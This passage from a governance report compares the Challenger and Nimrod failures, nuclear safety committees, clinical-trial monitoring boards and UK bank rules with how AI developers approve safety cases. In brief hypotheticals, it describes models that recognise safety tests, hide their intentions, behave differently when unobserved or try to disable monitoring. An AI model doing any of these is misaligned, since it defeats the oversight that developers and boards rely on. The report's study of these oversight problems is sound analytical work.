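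Thiokol raised this with Marshall in a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the engineers were recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought the engineers were only raising questions.

In a second conference that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly presented the evidence. Someone objected that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and said he had been trying to get the necessary data since October. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but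 would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that nothing in the data changed NASA's existing reasons for accepting the joint.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason and three other managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. The managers had some evidence to support them, because O-rings had still sealed in earlier tests after technicians cut large pieces out of them. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, rejoined the call and read from a handwritten page that Thiokol now recommended launching.

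Lund later testified that before every earlier flight, Marshall had made Thiokol prove that the boosters were ready. That evening, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he had not noticed the change until days afterwards.

Nobody could have proved that the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them did not, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Suppose each of six joints had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in the cold. The shuttle would have had an appalling 47% chance of losing at least one, yet an engineer who said that a particular joint would fail would have been wrong nine times in ten. Lund found himself following a rule that required proof that the launch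 was unsafe, so this uncertainty let it proceed. The same uncertainty would have stopped the launch if the people who wanted to go ahead had been required to prove it was safe.

Aldrich and Moore never heard about any of this. Between the two calls, Reinartz told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, about Thiokol's concerns. Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter up to Level II. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This isn't certain, because they would also have heard that Thiokol now officially recommended a launch, but an official who learned that the contractor had reversed itself in half an hour would have had good reason to ask why.

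The commission's chairman, William Rogers, complained that too many witnesses had in effect voted "maybe". He wanted people to take a stand and NASA to record it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

### Vaughan's explanation

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's main charge was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous, but did not warn senior officials or act quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also blamed pressure to fly more often and was especially harsh about Mulloy.

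The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. When a shuttle returned with a damaged O-ring, engineers studied the damage, decided that there was still a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. That kind of damage then counted as normal, and when a later flight had worse damage, they repeated the process and moved the limit again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone hiding anything or knowingly gambling with lives, and signs that look alarming after an accident can look routine to people who see them regularly.

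The two accounts agree on much of the history. The Rogers Commission itself wrote that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The accounts differ over whether the managers should have known better at the time, and therefore over the remedy. If managers kept a known danger to themselves, NASA needed better reporting. But if they had sincerely come to see the danger as normal, Moore would have learned from better reporting only that the joint had some erosion, as expected, and that everyone who understood it was content.

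Some of the testimony to the commission supports Vaughan. Boisjoly's main chart that night was one he had shown NASA before, and it included the rationale for continuing to fly. He told the commission that one of its test results had been his "comfort basis" for flights in ordinary weather. Thiokol's engineers had thus helped build the argument that Mulloy used against them. Vaughan's theory explains less about the evening itself, when the engineers saw that the cold was outside their experience and said so. But it can partly explain Reinartz's conduct, since he may have thought that a familiar problem was settled once Thiokol withdrew its objection.

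Haddon-Cave applied Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance" to the Nimrod's fuel leaks, and the same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose staff find that a model recognises 5% of its safety tests as tests, and they accept this after some discussion. The next model recognises 9%, and the one after that 14%. A board that compares each safety case with the previous one sees a small change every time. To notice the drift, directors would have to ask for the whole series and the limit that staff thought reasonable before they had any results.

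### A document nobody read and an objection nobody passed on

| | Nimrod safety case | Challenger launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared it | BAE Systems, then the ministry's project team | Morton Thiokol, for the boosters |
| Who reviewed it | QinetiQ | NASA managers at Marshall |
| Who accepted it | The ministry's project team | Moore, after Aldrich's review |
| What the authors knew | Many hazards were unresolved, including the fatal one | The engineers feared that the seals would fail in the cold |
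| What the approvers knew | They believed that the work was complete | Nothing about the objection or the waivers |
| Where it failed | Nobody checked the reports | Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and Reinartz kept the dispute at his level |

Nobody is known to have objected in the Nimrod case, so a better channel for objections would have helped little. The approvers needed to read the documents they already had. Moore would not have found the warning in the Challenger certificates, however carefully he read them, because it existed only in a telephone call and some charts that Thiokol had faxed to Marshall and the launch site.

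AI developers are exposed to both failures. Anthropic's directors receive every Risk Report, but that protects them from Moore's problem only if the report and the attached criticism contain the real doubts, and it doesn't protect them from the ministry's problem at all. A simple precaution would be to list unresolved risks on the report's first page, with the name of the person who accepted each one.

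Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest counterpart to Reinartz and can decide that a comparison with competitors is too minor to need a vote by the board and the trust. At OpenAI, the closest counterpart is whoever decides which determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group. The written dissents that OpenAI introduced for training runs would have helped Boisjoly, provided somebody above the project read them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers' concerns did reach people who could stop the release.

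### Where the comparison breaks down

The Nimrod had been in service for 30 years and the shuttle had flown 24 times, whereas a new AI model has no operating history. This ought to make it harder for a developer to assume that a model is safe anyway. But people can rely on the record of earlier models, and OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next. A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If every shuttle flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without one. A developer that took the same risk with each release would have a 61% chance of completing 12 releases without a disaster.

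The engineers also understood the physics. Anyone who looked at the Nimrod's drawings with the right question in mind could see that fuel and a very hot pipe were close together, and Boisjoly could explain why stiff rubber seals badly, even though he couldn't calculate how badly. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its intentions has no comparable theory. If managers at an AI developer demanded numbers as Marshall did, they could dismiss nearly every serious warning. Developers can test more easily than NASA, which could not send up a crew to see whether the O-rings held in the cold, because they can run a model thousands of times in a sealed environment. How useful these tests are depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

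The approvers also differed from those at an AI developer. The ministry and NASA were state agencies buying from suppliers. They did not profit from approving, and their own technical staff could question a supplier. An AI developer writes and approves its safety case inside one company, so its process starts with less independence than the two that failed. But that independence did not prevent either accident. Budget cuts and a launch schedule put officials under pressure, much as revenue does with executives, and in Challenger's case NASA's staff argued for the launch while the supplier's engineers argued against it. This is a reason for caution about arrangements like the government's review of GPT-5.6. The same caution applies equally to outside assessors, because QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems and still signed off the Nimrod safety case.

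The people in danger also had no say. Haddon-Cave quotes an RAF commander, Sir Clive Loader, who thought that air and ground crews had to help review the Nimrod's safety case because they knew most about how the aircraft really flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. A publicly released model could put anyone at risk. The closest equivalent to the Kinloss crews may be the employees who already work with the model every day, and a board could hear from some of them before it reads the case.

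## How nuclear operators, clinical trials and banks approve risk

A British nuclear operator that rejects its safety committee's advice must tell the regulator and explain why. In many large clinical trials, an outside committee sees results that the drug's manufacturer does not. British banks must name a senior manager for each important responsibility, and regulators can fine that person for failing to fulfil it. AI developers' boards have few comparable arrangements, although a developer could adopt parts of these without a new law.

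### Safety committees at British nuclear sites

A company needs a licence to operate a nuclear site in Britain, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the licence's conditions. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the 36 standard conditions. Under Condition 14, the company must have adequate arrangements for writing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires it to review those safety cases periodically. Under Condition 23, the safety case for an operation must identify the limits within which staff may carry it out. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover a model's whole life, as nuclear safety cases do for a plant.

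The company's staff write the case, its senior managers decide whether to accept it, and the board oversees them. Condition 13 also requires the company to consult a nuclear safety committee. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, which tells inspectors what to look for, says companies should refer their safety cases and the plant modifications most important to safety to this committee.

The nuclear committee has at least seven members. At least five must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the company's operation. Members don't count as independent if they are employees, directors, contractors or consultants of the company, or if they benefit from it in any other way beyond the fee for serving on the committee. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might not count as independent under this rule, since they are directors of the company's parent.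 However, no OpenAI executive sits on the SSC, while insiders can hold six of the seven seats on a nuclear committee.

ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference and any change to them, and a member has to leave if ONR objects to the appointment. A company therefore can't narrow the committee's role without ONR's approval. By contrast, when OpenAI's Appendix B left out the SSC's power to delay a release, outsiders could only guess whether the omission meant anything.

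### When the operator rejects the advice

The nuclear committee has no veto. ONR doesn't let a company require the committee to approve or endorse a proposal, because this could undermine the committee's advisory role. The committee may still advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it.

If the company rejects any of the committee's advice, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the company to record those reasons in the minutes of the relevant board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair. The company must send ONR a full record of every committee meeting within 14 days, so inspectors have a good chance of noticing advice that managers ignored.

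If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended more tests and the chief executive released the model anyway, the company's framework would not require it to tell anyone outside the company. A nuclear operator that overruled its safety committee would have to explain the decision to a regulator that can shut its plant. When a company must explain itself this way, a committee that can only advise may have more influence than one with a veto it is reluctant to use.

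The definition of advice is a weak point in this arrangement. An objection counts as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition, and the company may reject lesser points without telling ONR. Somebody has to judge which objections are serious enough, much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judges marginal risk. A chair who wanted to avoid a confrontation could record a serious objection as a minor one.

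ONR also allows for decisions that can't wait for a meeting. A company may arrange to consult whichever committee members it can reach, but only about a genuine safety problem and not for commercial convenience. It must then bring the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. Under this rule, an AI developer could not bypass its committee just because a competitor was about to launch.

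For some decisions the company also needs ONR's consent. ONR can require it before each stage of building, commissioning or modifying a plant, and before a new plant starts operating. It doesn't always require consent, and the company makes many smaller changes on its own authority. ONR can also order a company to shut down a plant, and the plant may not restart without ONR's consent. OpenAI's August post did not specify who could approve a restart.

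### What the inspectors found

ONR's inspectors sometimes sit in on committee meetings. *Hinkley Point C Nuclear* (2019) describes one at the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. Members compared the proposals with similar ones elsewhere, raised possible risks and, where appropriate, heard the views of the company's own independent safety reviewers. The inspector watched them discuss three items and judged that they challenged the proposals effectively. However, the company had submitted two of the items for information only, so the committee gave advice on just one.

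In ONR's *EDF NGL Corporate and Fleetwide* (2024), the inspector found robust challenge in the committee at EDF's British nuclear generating company, and a working system for tracking its formal advice to the board. But the minutes did not always make clear whether the company wanted advice on a paper, or what advice the committee had given. The company must notify ONR if it rejects the committee's advice, but this duty is much weaker when managers can't tell from the minutes what the advice was, because it is then hard to say that they rejected it.

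The inspector still rated the committee Green and asked for clearer minutes. Hinkley Point C's committee received the same rating in 2019 and again in ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023). None of this shows how often a committee has stopped something dangerous. ONR cautions that a company can comply with Condition 13 without having a fully effective committee.

### Committees that see a trial's results first

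A clinical trial typically compares patients who receive a new treatment with patients who receive a placebo or the usual care. Someone has to watch for harm during the trial, but the company that makes the treatment has a lot to gain from a good result. According to *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012), early randomised trials often left this monitoring to the investigators or the funder, who had no agreed numerical criteria for stopping a trial.

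Large clinical trials now often have a data monitoring committee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how one works in its guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, proposes its design and usually appoints the committee, whose members are mostly doctors or statisticians. The FDA's draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), advises sponsors to avoid appointing people with a financial interest in the result or strong views about the treatment.

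The committee usually meets in two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment and other matters that don't reveal which treatment is doing better. They then leave, and the members examine the unblinded results for each group with the statistician who prepared them. The sponsor normally doesn't see these results until the trial ends. After the meeting, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

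*Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics, sets out that a committee reviews the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients have finished. The committee tells the trial's leaders only whether it recommends continuing, so they can't redesign the trial to suit the early results. At an AI developer, by contrast, the executives usually see the results before the board does.

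The committee and the sponsor also agree in advance on how strong an early result must be to justify stopping, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false success. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. With five evenly spaced checks, stopping at the first apparent effect, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at each early check to keep the overall chance at 5%.

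The FDA generally accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping one because of benefit. The committee may also depart from the agreed limits, for example if a drug clearly works but a new side effect is emerging. Some trials have no formal limits. *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, leaves stopping to its committee's judgement. One of that committee's three members represents people who use mental health services, so the people at risk are represented, as the Nimrod's crews were not.

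### A hormone trial that stopped three years early

The Women's Health Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested whether hormone therapy prevented heart disease in women after menopause. In one trial, 8,506 women took oestrogen with progestin and 8,102 took a placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for an average of 8.5 years.

The trial's planners expected the hormones might increase breast cancer, so they set a limit for it in advance. They also agreed on a combined index of serious outcomes, including heart disease, stroke, cancers, hip fractures and death, to help the committee weigh harm against benefit. In 2000 and 2001, the committee had the women told that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased slightly. It let the trial continue because the overall balance was still uncertain.

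On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the committee recommended stopping. Breast cancer had crossed its limit, and the index supported the conclusion that the hormones were doing more harm than good. The investigators published these rates in *JAMA* that July:

| Outcome | Cases per 10,000 women a year, hormones | Cases per 10,000 women a year, placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 |
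| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 |

A doctor treating a few dozen of these women would not have noticed eight extra breast cancers per 10,000 women a year. The committee could see the difference because it had the results for both groups. The breast cancer limit gave it a reason to act that nobody could dismiss as a reaction to one bad month. It still had to judge whether fewer fractures and colorectal cancers made up for the harm.

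A parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued until early 2004, when the NIH stopped it because of an increase in strokes. The results had not crossed any stopping limit, and the committee was divided over whether to stop the trial or continue it and warn the women. As in any trial, the decision was the sponsor's, and the sponsor here, the NIH, had no product to sell. A drug company would have had a stronger motive to side with the members who wanted to continue.

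A company that ignored its committee would still face checks from the FDA, which can halt a trial and later decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA can also request the committee's minutes after the trial, according to *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a summary of the 2024 draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Data monitoring committees for clinical trials have become more common and more formal since 2006. According to the FDA's draft guidance, sponsors now use them in smaller trials, and their charters, which set out their procedures, have grown longer. Longer charters may prevent disputes, but the added procedure can also give members less reason to think about what the results mean.

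### How British banks approve their capital

A bank's capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Each year, a British bank's executives and risk staff estimate how much capital the bank needs to survive severe losses. They submit the resulting document, the internal capital adequacy assessment, to the board for approval.

After the board approves the bank's capital assessment, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, questions it and sets its own requirement. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets after adjusting for their risk. The basic international minimum is 8%, or £8 billion of capital. The directors conclude that the bank needs another £1 billion to cover risks missing from the basic formula. If the PRA thinks it needs another £2 billion, the bank must have £10 billion rather than the directors'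 £9 billion, before any extra buffers. The bank can contest a formal requirement before a tribunal, but it can't simply keep its own figure.

The PRA's staff have also read other banks' assessments and can recognise an unusually optimistic one. METR, which has reviewed work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, may be the nearest equivalent for AI, but it can't impose requirements on either company.

A board and a supervisor can agree on how much capital a bank needs and still miss a serious risk. In June 2007, the PRA's predecessor approved the use of internal risk models by the mortgage lender Northern Rock to calculate its capital. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. Its capital calculation mainly covered loan losses, but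 the run began before large losses appeared.

### Naming the manager responsible

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager's appointment, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. For example, one named manager is responsible for the bank's internal stress tests. The regime also covers the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees.

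If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators have to prove that the manager didn't take those steps. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped this in 2016.

The closest parallel to approving a safety case involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers' data to a new computer system in 2018. The move left many customers unable to access their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready. Abarca had received assurances from the supplier, but the PRA expected him to question them. Delaware law imposes no such penalty on directors who accept a weak safety case in good faith.

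It is harder to tell whether the regime changed conduct in general. In a PRA evaluation published in December 2020, a large majority of the firms surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. They were answering their own supervisor, though, and British banks had also faced new rules on pay and capital since the crisis, so the survey can't isolate the regime's effect. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that banks often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, which suggests that some were training staff to follow a procedure they didn't understand.

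Regulators have fined few managers under the regime. This could mean that the threat of a fine works or that managers don't expect to be fined, and a board's record of few refusals is ambiguous in the same way. Managers also have a reason to collect evidence of their "reasonable steps" even if those steps don't make the bank safer.

### What an AI developer could copy

| Feature | How a developer could use it | What it depends on |
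|---|---|---|
| Own access to data | Outside testers send their results to the board's safety committee before executives can edit them | Testers who can run good tests without the developer's help |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | The committee agrees before the final tests which results would delay a release | Measures that people accept as signs of danger |
| Recorded rejection of advice | Executives who overrule safety advice send their reasons to the board and to an outside authority | An authority that understands the reasons and can act on them |
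| Named responsibility | One executive signs for each residual risk, and the board knows who it is | Someone able to penalise that person, and a standard for reasonable care |

The data monitoring committee is the hardest of these to copy in full. A drug company can wait until a trial ends to see the results, because the drug doesn't change, but AI researchers need to see failures to fix the model. A developer could get some of the benefit by withholding a few tests from its researchers until the end of development and having outsiders run them for the board. Transluce's promise to give the SSC its unredacted findings is a step in this direction, though it covers only a short pilot.

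Fixed criteria would be easier to adopt, and they would stop staff from repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test. If staff run the test five times and report only the best result, the model has a 41% chance of passing, assuming the runs are independent. A committee could prevent this by agreeing on the number of runs in advance and asking for all the results.

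Choosing the measure is much more difficult. Doctors agree on what a stroke is and can count strokes in both groups. A developer can't compare the world with its model to a world without it, and a catastrophe might happen only once. It would have to rely on warning signs, such as how often a model tries to disable its monitoring, and researchers may disagree about how much these reveal. Northern Rock is a reason for the committee to look beyond the agreed measures.

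A developer could start recording rejected advice almost immediately. OpenAI could choose the attorneys general of California and Delaware as the outside authority, since they already rely on the SSC's oversight. They can go to court, but they don't have ONR's technical staff, so they might need help judging whether executives had a good reason to overrule a warning about a model's behaviour.

Named responsibility would work at least partly without a regulator, because a board can cut an executive's pay or dismiss them. OpenAI's planned performance reviews for research leaders are a step towards this. But a board can find it hard to discipline a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The British regime avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't depend on the bank's staff or investors.

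Stronger outside checks would also take up developers' time and money. A 2022 UK government review of ONR warned that companies may "gold-plate" their safety measures when they overestimate what a regulator wants. The reviewers had seen no evidence that this was happening on a significant scale, and they found several cases in which ONR's intervention had improved value for money.
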